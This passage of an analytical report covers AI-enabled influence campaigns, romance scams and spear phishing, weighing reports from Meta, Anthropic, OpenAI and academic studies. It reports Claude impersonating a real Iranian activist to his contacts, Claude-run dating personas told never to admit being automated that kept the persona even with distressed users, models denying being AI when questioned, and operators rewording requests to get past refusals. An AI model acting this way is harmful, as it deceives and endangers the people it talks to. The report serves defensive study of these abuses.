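### Whether swarms are already in use

Three other sources seem to contradict the *Times*. In its August report, Meta wrote that it had not yet seen threat actors use agents "extensively at scale". In October, Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X have been posting less, whereas heavy use of agents would be expected to increase posting.

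Meta's statement that the use of agents isn't extensive is compatible with a few crude campaigns. Meta also reported that it had disrupted multiple networks whose operators were experimenting with tools to automate creating and distributing content.

The *Times* quoted Meta as saying that AI was now part of systems that work "with minimal human intervention". In the report, the phrase continues "per unit of output", and Meta says only that the cases "suggest a transition" towards such systems. People can still run a campaign that needs very little human work per comment. For example, a team of five might set every goal, choose every target and check the results each morning while its software writes 10,000 comments. Meta's example was the Israeli network with the automated comments, which fits this description well.

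Schroeder and colleagues used a stricter standard than the *Times*. They were looking for fully autonomous swarms operating at scale, and the officials described neither full autonomy nor scale. They also expect mixed human and AI operations to come first, and consider these the most immediate concern. A campaign in which people choose the goals and agents run the accounts is a mixed operation.

The Two Six study needs more explanation, because it has the most data and covers a rather different population. The company, an American defence contractor, trained machine-learning models to identify accounts on X that shared pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material and either behaved like bots or misrepresented who ran them. It then compared 2024, 2025 and 2026:

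- The accounts' post volumes fell by half.
- The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country.
- The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones.
- Pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages, up from two in 2024.
- Accounts posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones fell silent for a long stretch each day, as if asleep.

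Two Six concludes that the operators are probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to produce more of them. It also concludes that they are not widely using agents to open accounts, because the number of accounts hasn't grown much and operators are reusing old ones for new campaigns.

Most of the networks described in the *Times* fall outside this study. It covers only one platform and excludes Iranian and Israeli operations. It also excludes accounts that post only about another country's politics without mentioning Russia, Ukraine or China. It would miss a Chinese agent that posed as a retired teacher in Ohio and complained about petrol prices, a disguise that an operator trying to mislead Americans might well choose.

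The same limits help explain why X announced 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts while Two Six found at most 11,000 pro-Chinese accounts active in any year. Two Six counts only accounts that share pro-Chinese content and persist over time, so it leaves out dormant accounts, short-lived accounts and those that post about other things.

The fall in posting may also partly reflect a change in which accounts the models detect. On average, about one in seven of the accounts they flagged was a false alarm, and they missed about one in six of those they should have found. If the best-run accounts have become more human-like, the models may now miss more of them. Two Six's explanation, that operators post less to avoid detection, is at least as plausible.

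The sources disagree about who opens the accounts. The officials say that agents did, while Two Six finds little sign of this on X, and IntelEye says that it bought its accounts. The officials could be right about a few campaigns even if most operators still buy or recycle accounts. But account creation is the part of the *Times* investigation that most needs independent confirmation, particularly since a ready supply of old accounts gives operators little reason to automate opening new ones.

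Every source that measured the networks' results found that they were poor. In the Two Six data, the typical account got one engagement, such as a like or share, for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 pro-Russian accounts each year did better. They had tens of thousands of followers, averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post, and wrote much of what the other accounts passed on. The Israeli network that Meta described was similar, with a few main accounts that had an audience and many that supported them. Agents can fill the supporting roles cheaply. It is less clear that they can build an account people want to follow, although the Iranian campaign's 80,000 followers would suggest that they can, if most of them were real.

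The evidence suggests that a handful of operators have put agents in charge of false accounts on live platforms, but the practice doesn't yet appear to be common. It is much harder to establish how independently the agents worked. Meta publishes technical indicators for the networks it removes, so other researchers can check its findings about the accounts. But when operators run an open-weight model, the agents' instructions and decisions are on the operators' own machines, and outsiders may never see them.

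## Influence operations found by AI developers

When an operator uses a hosted model such as Claude or ChatGPT, every instruction passes through the developer's servers. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore read the operator's requests, the model's output and its refusals, which outsiders can't see when a campaign runs on an open-weight model. Both companies search this traffic for influence operations, ban the accounts behind them and publish some of the cases.

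Anthropic's first report of this kind, in 2025, included only one influence case, the operator who sold campaigns through a hundred personas. Anthropic called the business "influence-as-a-service". Claude helped to create the personas, chose what they liked, wrote comments, wrote instructions for image generators and judged the results. The messages resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm a link to any state. Its investigators used software that groups and summarises large numbers of conversations. This probably helps with such cases, because a single request to decide whether a persona should like a post looks harmless, and investigators need to see many of them to recognise a campaign.

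Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers nine influence operations, including the 70 fabricated news sites and the Central African radio campaign. Claude did quite different jobs in three of the others.

| | Malaysia | Bangladesh | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Sellers of a commercial platform, linked by Anthropic to an Istanbul company that denies involvement | One person in Gaibandha District | People linked to an exiled opposition movement, at least four of whom work for its media |
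| What Claude did | Built software, rewrote news, drafted dossiers | Wrote headlines, stories and image prompts | Impersonated an activist, profiled people, produced posts |
| What people did | Chose the targets and reworded requests that Claude had refused | Wrote the program, chose the politics and arranged publication | Set the doctrine, corrected and approved output |
| Reported refusals | Several, some partial | None | None |
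| How it came to light | Internal detection | Internal investigation | Internal investigation |
| Breakout Scale | Category Two | Category Three | Category Two |

### The platform aimed at Malaysian voters

The sellers of the Malaysian platform presented it as a tool against disinformation. Their own documents advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

The platform used census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, to target voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty. It managed about 1,000 fake X accounts through dashboards that Claude helped build. It also ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, where Claude rewrote real outlets' articles for publication under false names. The site also carried stories from Russian and Chinese state media with their origin removed. The operators used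 Claude to work on dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. When Claude searched for evidence to support allegations against named people, it found none.

Users of the dashboards could set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views for the sitting prime minister's account. This doesn't show that he ordered the views or knew about them, since anyone can buy views for a politician.

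The dashboards also recorded figures in the millions for a senior government official's account. These numbers come from the operators' own software, and Anthropic could not verify them. Even if they are correct, they would mostly measure the platform's activity. For example, 1,000 accounts supplying 1,000 views each would produce a million views with no real readers.

Claude refused or partly refused several requests. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly suggested a psychological operation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. Much of the work would have looked ordinary, because a dashboard that tracks likes and views is a normal marketing product.

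The Malaysian operation had ten times as many accounts as the one in 2025, but it was not clearly more autonomous. Claude decided what individual accounts should do in the 2025 operation. It helped to "engineer and run" the Malaysian network, but Anthropic describes no similar decisions about individual posts. The platform probably belongs on the second step of the ladder, where human operators use AI-generated text.

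### One person's fake-news pipeline in Bangladesh

The Bangladeshi operator wrote a program that asked Claude for invented Bengali news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic attributes at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts to the operator, the output of 100 batches. The stories supported the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents or planning Taliban-style rule. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the operation.

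The operator then converted the text into audio and video, and a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube about a month ahead. The operator said the material was for continuous livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural supporters who could not read well. The stories had to be simple "so even village people understand".

Anthropic says the Bangladeshi pipeline ran "semi-autonomously with minimal human oversight". The company also used "semi-autonomously" in 2025 to describe an operation in which Claude chose how each persona responded to strangers. The Bangladeshi pipeline made no such choices, and would have produced the same kind of batch however viewers reacted to the last one. A pipeline that doesn't adapt to its audience is far from a swarm, even if it runs for weeks without a person. The operator's 29 accounts were accounts with Anthropic, used in rotation to get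 around its limits, not personas that argued with voters.

Anthropic could count the stories because Claude wrote them, but it knew much less about their audience. It found matching videos on several channels across the three platforms, but no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond those channels' audiences. Its Category Three rating therefore looks too high, because on Nimmo's scale that category is for material that spreads to new communities on several platforms. The rating would be right if independent channels had picked up the videos, but if the operator ran all the channels, Category Two would fit better, as it did for the Malaysian platform. A one-category difference between two of these operations therefore doesn't mean much.

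### The shared agent and the impersonated activist

The operation aimed at Iran comes closest to a swarm. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). The people involved used a shared agent platform named "Viktor", which ran on Claude. Each workspace had long-term memory files listing approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. The agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session.

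Shared files of this kind also reduce the need for meetings. Anthropic notes that people who produce content from a central set-up don't have to coordinate with or even know one another. The agents in the USC experiment likewise did most of their coordinating with only a shared goal.

The users had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then told Claude in Persian that it was now the activist. Claude held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise an AI was involved. The impersonation accounts also sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

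Operators who steal an identity don't have to build trust from nothing, as most swarms do, because a copy of a friend starts with the friend's reputation. However, the real person can warn everybody as soon as he finds out.

The group also collected data from more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran and sorted them by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. It analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. On Instagram, automated accounts posted on coordinated schedules, and their early posts avoided naming the movement. Much of the output replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the MEK's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom".

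People still supervised the work through a committee that approved material and correctors who passed drafts to managers. The agent presumably had more freedom in live conversations than in its articles, because a committee could hardly approve each reply in time. Anthropic suspects that the movement assigned the work centrally but could not verify how much control the movement had, because the accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination.

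The operation got a Category Two rating because its material spread mainly through the movement's own media and supporting accounts. Anthropic couldn't measure how many real people responded to those accounts. It says one aim was to recruit people inside Iran, but does not report that anyone joined. The rating probably understates the possible harm, since a single deceptive conversation could endanger someone in Iran who has already been arrested.

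### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute was a Russian-run fake research institute that looked convincing but reached few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) shows that ChatGPT had a limited role in the operation. The operators, who were very likely in Russia, used it mainly to write posts and comments promoting the institute on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. They told it to hide any signs in the language that they were Russian.

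OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. They credited one, about migration, to an Australian professor of food science. Other texts were apparently machine translations. One piece called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" of parties the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. The site also had a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good, and a list of supposed experts that included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky.

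Despite this effort, typical posts had few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The operation's Telegram channels did better, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though it is unclear how many were real. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. The company could not determine how the Russian operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

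An earlier OpenAI case gives better evidence about what produces reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network linked to Rybar, a large pro-Russian Telegram channel. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different X accounts. Their views ranged from 57, for an account with 827 followers, to more than 150,000, for an account with over 600,000 followers. Because the tweets came from the same prompt, the size of the existing audience is by far the most likely explanation for the gap, though differences in wording may have contributed.

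Other operations reached audiences through the press. In a second case from February, a user probably based in Russia wrote articles for African news websites, many under the name of an invented academic, "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI found 53 articles online with his byline. The operation's Facebook pages had few followers, but it was rated a low Category Four because real outlets published its articles. Anthropic also found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material. Using AI to write more text does not give an operator access to news outlets or state media.

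### What developers can see and what they miss

An AI developer can sometimes read an operator's intentions in what the operator writes to the model, while a social media company has to infer them from what the accounts do. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Employees of Iranian state institutions hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their employers and jobs in conversations with Claude. The French advertising agency behind the 70 fabricated news sites rewrote the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. The sites looked independent to readers, but Anthropic could see that one customer was behind them all.

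Developers may also see a campaign before it starts. Even a small use of AI can lead them to the rest of an operation. For example, the promotional posts for the Burke Institute led OpenAI to the copied articles and the Telegram channels.

Once a campaign is live, platforms can see more of it than AI developers can. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see what happens after that point, and it depends on public posts and other companies' data to find out. Operators also split their work between models. Claude could not generate images, so the Bangladeshi operator probably used its image prompts with another company's model. The user behind "Dr Godsin" used both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Each developer may therefore see only part of a campaign, and that part may look harmless.

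AI developers find some influence operations through outside tips. OpenAI began investigating the "Godsin" operation after a lead from Meta. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in its report this way. A tip from OpenAI led it to a Kenyan campaign that produced tweets in batches of 50, and a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led it to the Central African radio campaign. The radio campaign got the highest Breakout rating in the report, so Anthropic's own detection seems to have missed the most successful of the nine.

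### Refusals and bans as a defence

In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. OpenAI says the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

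OpenAI then found the campaign's memes and one of its hashtags on several websites. They had almost no audience, and the videos on one YouTube channel had at most four views each. The user said that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. That must have done more damage than having to write the plan without help, so the refusal probably wasn't the reason for the small audience.

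The same user's reports contain much larger claims about Chinese operations in general, including 300 staff in one province and the use of Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could confirm only parts of this. According to one report, fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) of more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms got more than 300 shares or comments. This admission of failure is more believable than most of the user's figures, because people who report to their superiors have good reason to exaggerate their success.

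The case also shows a drawback of banning users quickly. If OpenAI had banned the user right after the refusal, it would not have seen the later reports and might never have learned that the campaign had started. But an operator can keep using the model while the developer watches.

A determined operator can open a new account after a ban. The Bangladeshi operator used 29 accounts, and Anthropic expects further attempts. It has built automated detection for the operation's patterns of behavior, which should be more useful than blocking a list of names. The Kenyan operator was a repeat offender on OpenAI's service and was also using Claude, so an operator banned by one company can continue at another.

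A ban also doesn't remove software that operators have already built. The operators of the Malaysian platform may still have the software Claude helped write, and much of it could run without Claude. They would need another model to rewrite the news, but many models can do that.

A developer can't ban the users of an open-weight model, because it has no accounts to close, and a model whose safety training has been removed may not refuse harmful requests. The agent-run campaigns that American officials described in September ran on open-weight models, and each successful ban gives an operator another reason to switch to one.

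Switching models would have been easy for the Bangladeshi operator, whose lurid headlines didn't require a very capable one. Building something like the Malaysian platform is harder, and losing access to a strong coding model might slow an operator down. Convenience also keeps some people on hosted services. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of operators, probably Chinese, who used ChatGPT even though capable Chinese models were available. OpenAI could not say why. Bans will probably keep catching operators like these, while more careful ones leave hosted services.

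### How far to trust the developers' accounts

Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel, so they are not a representative sample. They don't show how many operations the company missed or how many innocent customers it banned by mistake. Anthropic also describes a few refusals by Claude, but it doesn't compare them with the number of similar requests Claude fulfilled, so they don't show how often Claude refuses.

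The companies also have a commercial interest in publishing these cases, because a ban makes them look vigilant and a frightening case makes their models look powerful. OpenAI has a more direct conflict of interest in its June report. One group of operators posted that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills, and the other was linked to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI needs data centres, and it benefits if people associate opposition to them with China.

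OpenAI reported that most of the posts got little or no engagement, and it rated the second campaign Category One, the lowest. It also acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had. But a reader who remembers only the headline may conclude that China is behind the opposition to data centres. The baseless accusation against the protesters in Utah shows how such a belief can hurt people.

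Some of the most useful details are embarrassing to the companies, which makes them easier to believe. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that one person had used 29 accounts, that operators had talked their way around Claude's refusals, and that Claude had impersonated a real man to his friends.

Attribution is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic publishes domains, account names and other technical indicators, which researchers can use to examine a network, but the evidence connecting the network to a particular customer is mostly in private conversations and account records.

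In the Malaysian case, Anthropic reported "clear links" between the platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. BBS denied being involved in the operation, knowing about it or approving it, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* reported that the company blamed a similarity of names. Nobody else can tell who is right without seeing the account records.

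Malaysian politicians called for a joint investigation in September, and the communications regulator, the MCMC, said it would review the matter (The Straits Times, *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA*, 2026). On 18 November the regulator was still seeking further information from Anthropic (The Star, *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation*, 2026). Five days later, the deputy communications minister told parliament that Anthropic had not replied and that the investigation had made no further progress (Morden, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*, 2026).

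The regulator is not an ideal judge of the case either. The platform's operators had tried to win a contract from it, although Anthropic found no evidence that they succeeded, and the request for a million artificial views was meant to help the sitting prime minister. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records and no stake in Malaysian politics would be better placed to check the attribution.

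## Romance and investment scams run by AI agents

Scammers also need large numbers of false identities. In *romance-baiting*, a scammer builds a relationship with a stranger over weeks before asking for money or steering them into a false investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Most of the work is typing messages to people who can't see the sender, so AI agents seem well suited to it. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed people from inside the business and then tested an agent against human partners (*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 2025).

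### Hook, Line and Sinker

Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 5 victims and 145 insiders. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The interviews describe three stages:

1. **Hook.** Workers message strangers in bulk, often pretending to have a wrong number. They ask about age, job, family and investment experience, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious.
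2. **Line.** For weeks or months, workers message the target every day as a persona who is usually attractive, wealthy and self-made. The persona brings up investing only gradually.
3. **Sinker.** Senior staff take over and move the victim to a fake trading platform. They often let the victim withdraw a small profit, then press for larger sums. When the victim tries to get the money out, they invent fees.

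Low-level workers handle the first two stages from scripts. "We just had to copy and paste," one survivor said. These workers made up 87% of the staff in a division of about 300 people in Myanmar. The paper's abstract applies that percentage to scam labour in general, although it comes from this one division. The evidence for the handover is broader, since 127 of the 145 insiders described it.

All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI, from late 2024 onward, said that workers used ChatGPT every day to polish and translate messages and to draft replies based on the chat so far. The workers then pasted the results into the conversation, which puts them on the second step of the ladder of autonomy, human operators with AI text. Some insiders described trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once, but none described an agent running the whole Line stage. They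 said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so 34 out of 34 doesn't mean that every compound uses ChatGPT. But the operators described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), including a scam network apparently based in Cambodia, were also adding AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it.

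### A seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an agent could manage the Line stage alone. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, for what they described as a study of online relationships. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner worked at the university and had six hours' training in scammers' methods. The other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with a memory and a casual texting style. The volunteers thought both partners were human, and all the conversations were platonic.

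On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted each partner and how connected they felt. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

The agent got a higher overall trust score than the human partner (*p* = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner. The difference in trust that the partner would keep promises could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.076). The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, and 46% installed its app, while 18% installed the human partner's.

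Those percentages represent about ten people for the agent and four for the human. The researchers call the difference significant but report no test for it. Since every volunteer received both requests, its significance depends on how many people installed both apps, which the paper doesn't report. On a standard test for paired answers, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's. The requests also differed in content. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the agent recommended a productivity app that its persona had supposedly helped to improve, so installing it may have felt like a favour to a friend.

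The trust result is more reliable, but it compares the agent with university employees who were doing this as part of their jobs. Real scammers have months of practice, and many face violence if they miss their quotas, so the trial can't show that an agent is better than a real scammer. It also can't be used to predict how many people would hand over money, because both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, which made installing an app seem much safer than if a stranger had suggested it.

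The trial shows that an agent could keep up a false identity for a week with people who expected a human. The agent forgot one volunteer's name and introduced itself twice, but people accepted its excuses. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," one volunteer wrote afterwards. Both models are well out of date, so a current agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

After the researchers told the 22 volunteers that one of their chat partners had been an AI, 20 correctly guessed which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. Alternatively, people may be able to spot an agent fairly well once they have a reason to look, in which case a timely warning might protect them. The trial didn't test this, because no volunteer received a warning during the chats.

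### Why the filters missed it

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether the safety filters that AI companies offer developers would detect such a scam. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations covering the Hook and Line stages, and human experts reviewed 40% of them for realism.

| Filter | Romance-baiting chats flagged | Tax scams flagged | E-commerce scams flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
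| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 2.0% | 97.6% | 75.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 18.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Google's Perspective | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

Whenever a filter flagged a romance-baiting chat, it did so for the wrong reason. For example, OpenAI's tool flagged an affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment. That tool and Perspective mainly check for abusive language, so they missed the other scams as well. Llama Guard can detect a scam that contains threats or a strange payment request, but the romance-baiting chats ended before anyone asked for money. A filter that blocked these chats would also block many real courtships.

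The researchers suggest examining whole conversations for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. This is sensible, but it works only if one system has access to both parts of the conversation. Scammers often move the target to an encrypted app, and different people handle the final stage.

Asking the models directly didn't reveal that they were AI either. When the researchers instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a person and then repeatedly asked whether they were AI, the models denied it every time.

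### The dating apps where AI held the conversations

A real operation relied on the same weakness in April 2026. Anthropic found that a China-based studio had built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three in four of the profiles that users saw were personas run by Claude. In two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person.

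In this case agents did hold the conversations. They had instructions never to admit being automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each user through a fixed series of conversational stages. The studio also hired gig workers to do what Claude couldn't, such as make live video calls and follow users on social media, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine. Even these workers mostly tapped on replies that another AI model had suggested.

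The apps limited how much users could message and charged in-app coins for more. Users were paying for the deceptive conversation, so the scam didn't need a Sinker stage. A romance-baiting syndicate needs skilled staff to persuade somebody to invest their savings, but the studio could profit from small payments without them. Anthropic doesn't report how much the studio earned.

Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, because its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. In a few cases, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm while reasoning but still replied as the persona.

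The personas belong on the third step of the ladder, supervised agents. It is less clear whether they formed a swarm. They shared a goal and needed little supervision, but Anthropic doesn't describe them dividing up work or learning from one another.

### Operations where AI mainly supplied material

The fraud network Meta described in August was much larger, with more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, but AI had a narrower role. The operators flooded Facebook Groups with AI-generated images, including religious, political and celebrity ones, to get people to react. They then contacted those who did, mostly Americans, and told them they had won a prize. The supposed winners had to move to another service, give personal details and pay a fee, typically in gift cards.

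Meta linked the core of the network to people in Nigeria. A few devices controlled a very large number of accounts. Codes in the posts apparently tracked each campaign, much as advertisers track theirs. Many users took the posts for ordinary junk and probably never reported them. Meta doesn't say who or what wrote the private messages, so there is evidence that AI was used to find victims, but not that it was used to talk to them.

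Two Cambodian operations fall between these cases. In one, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", scammers posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. They used both manual ChatGPT prompting and an automated chatbot, which OpenAI considered unusual, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Intelligence Report Identifies New Tactics in AI-Enhanced Scams*.

The other operation was probably based in or around Poipet, a border city known for scam compounds. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the scammers used ChatGPT to create personas, forge documents, and write and translate messages. They switched between romance, investment, gambling and fake police fine scams, sometimes with the same target. People appear to have run these chats with AI's help, and the operation may have reached hundreds of targets.

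### Why fraud suits cheap agents better than politics does

A scammer needs only a few strangers to pay, while a political operator usually has to influence a large public. As a hypothetical example, if agents talked to 25,000 people and 1% of them lost $200 each, the scammer would take in $50,000. Changing the votes of those 250 people would rarely decide a national election.

Scammers can also tell what works more easily than the operators of political swarms, who have to guess from likes and replies whether anyone has changed their mind. Because a scammer's goal is payment, an operator can compare two personas by how much money each brings in and drop the worse one. On the dating apps, this information could arrive within minutes. In romance-baiting, the money may come only after weeks of conversation.

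Private conversations also help scammers because no bystander can contradict the persona. The Poipet scammers told their targets to keep the conversations secret. A mistake may lose the operator only one target. The accounts also don't need to agree with one another in public, so they leave less evidence of coordination. If agents cost little enough, an operator can pursue people who would not be worth a human scammer's time.

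Scammers, unlike propagandists, have to collect money. Meta found that AI had not automated fraud from end to end. The remaining bottlenecks include setting up convincing businesses that can accept payments, moving money without alarming the victim, and laundering it. These steps give the authorities a chance to intervene. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), a team that works with banks to stop fraudulent transfers froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in its 2025 cases.

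### Losses, and the part attributed to AI

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The FBI figures for the most relevant categories are:

| Category | Reported losses, 2025 | Part reported as AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and similar confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
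| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

Romance-baiting could appear in either of the first two rows, because it combines a false romance with a false investment. Investment losses rose by 32% from 2024, and romance losses rose by 38%. The tables on older victims have no AI figures for earlier years, so they can't show whether AI-related losses are growing.

The AI figures depend largely on what victims noticed. According to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, people filing a complaint first choose a type of crime and only then can add the label "AI related". A victim of a good imitation has no reason to add it. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked said that scammers used ChatGPT daily, yet only 2% of romance losses carry the label. Many victims don't know that they are being defrauded. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 people that they were victims of cryptocurrency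 investment fraud. Of these, 78% had been unaware of it, and the FBI referred 38 for suicide intervention.

Many victims of investment scams probably don't realise that AI may be involved. The FBI argues that the gap between total and AI-related investment losses shows this, but some of the gap presumably comes from scammers who don't use AI. The "AI-related" label could also overstate AI's importance. A victim might choose it because the scam offered a fake AI trading program, or because one profile photo looked artificial. Even when scammers did use AI, they might have stolen the same money without it.

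The Consumer Federation of America tried to allow for unreported crime and estimated total losses of $148.2 billion and AI-enabled losses of $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both are about seven times the FBI's figures. The AI estimate therefore seems to be the FBI's figure scaled up, so it would also depend on victims knowing whether they were talking to an AI.

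No official figure measures how much money AI agents took by holding conversations themselves. The $893 million covers many uses of AI, including cloned voices and fake photos, so it can't be used as an estimate.

### Forced labour and what automation might change

Many of the people who type these messages are victims too. Syndicates in Southeast Asia lure workers with false job offers, then hold them in guarded compounds and force them to run scams. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Managers keep workers in debt by charging them inflated prices, and one survivor described a fee for "breathing seaside air".

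The Poipet operation's ChatGPT accounts contained similar evidence. Its staff used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas, and to keep records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish what had happened to any particular worker.

Gressel and colleagues expect syndicates to automate the Hook and Line stages eventually, while people keep control of the Sinker. Models are getting cheaper, and agents don't need dormitories, which police can raid. The dating apps show that agents can already hold such conversations on a large scale. But the researchers go too far when they call full automation inevitable. The Poipet operation was still recruiting people to chat, and a syndicate that pays its workers almost nothing has less reason to replace them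 than an ordinary business does.

Automation could reduce the demand for new captives. It could also let a syndicate keep the same workers and make each one handle more victims, as in the trials some insiders described. There is no evidence so far that it has freed anybody. Some workers might move to jobs that agents do badly, such as the video calls the dating-app studio gave to gig workers.

Raids on scam centres would probably become less useful if AI agents replaced the people working there. In May 2026, Meta joined American and Thai authorities and other companies in an operation against scam centres. Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and Groups, SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits, and the Thai police made 63 arrests. Such pressure already seems to push some scam centres into other countries, and software would be much easier to move than hundreds of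 captives.

Gressel and colleagues learned how scam compounds operate largely from people who had been forced to work in them. If a few managers ran the same scam with AI agents on rented servers, far fewer people could describe it to investigators.

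## Automated spear phishing and phone fraud

Phishing needs far less conversation than a romance scam. The attacker sends a message that seems to come from somebody the target trusts, and one click or disclosed password may be enough. Most phishing emails go unchanged to thousands of people. *Spear phishing* takes time because the attacker writes a message for one named target, using facts about that person. *Vishing*, or voice phishing, needs a caller for the length of every call. The labour required has limited both kinds of attack, and researchers have tested how much of it AI can replace.

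### The 2024 trial

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that researched its targets, wrote to them and recorded who clicked. They tested it on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities. The participants expected targeted marketing emails but didn't know that the emails would imitate phishing or that anyone would track their clicks.

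| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| The same, with a person able to correct it | 56% |

The tool's profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the participants, and 4% of the profiles described the wrong person. Each email cost about 4 cents. The researchers also did the same work by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes each.

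The equal scores don't mean that the AI wrote as well as the experts. The experts wrote one email about research jobs for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI's true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. Participants had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made them easy to find online.

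The result was still a clear advance on 2023, when AI-written phishing needed human help to match experts. The study appeared in a journal in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. By then the models it used, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were long out of date.

### Older volunteers in California

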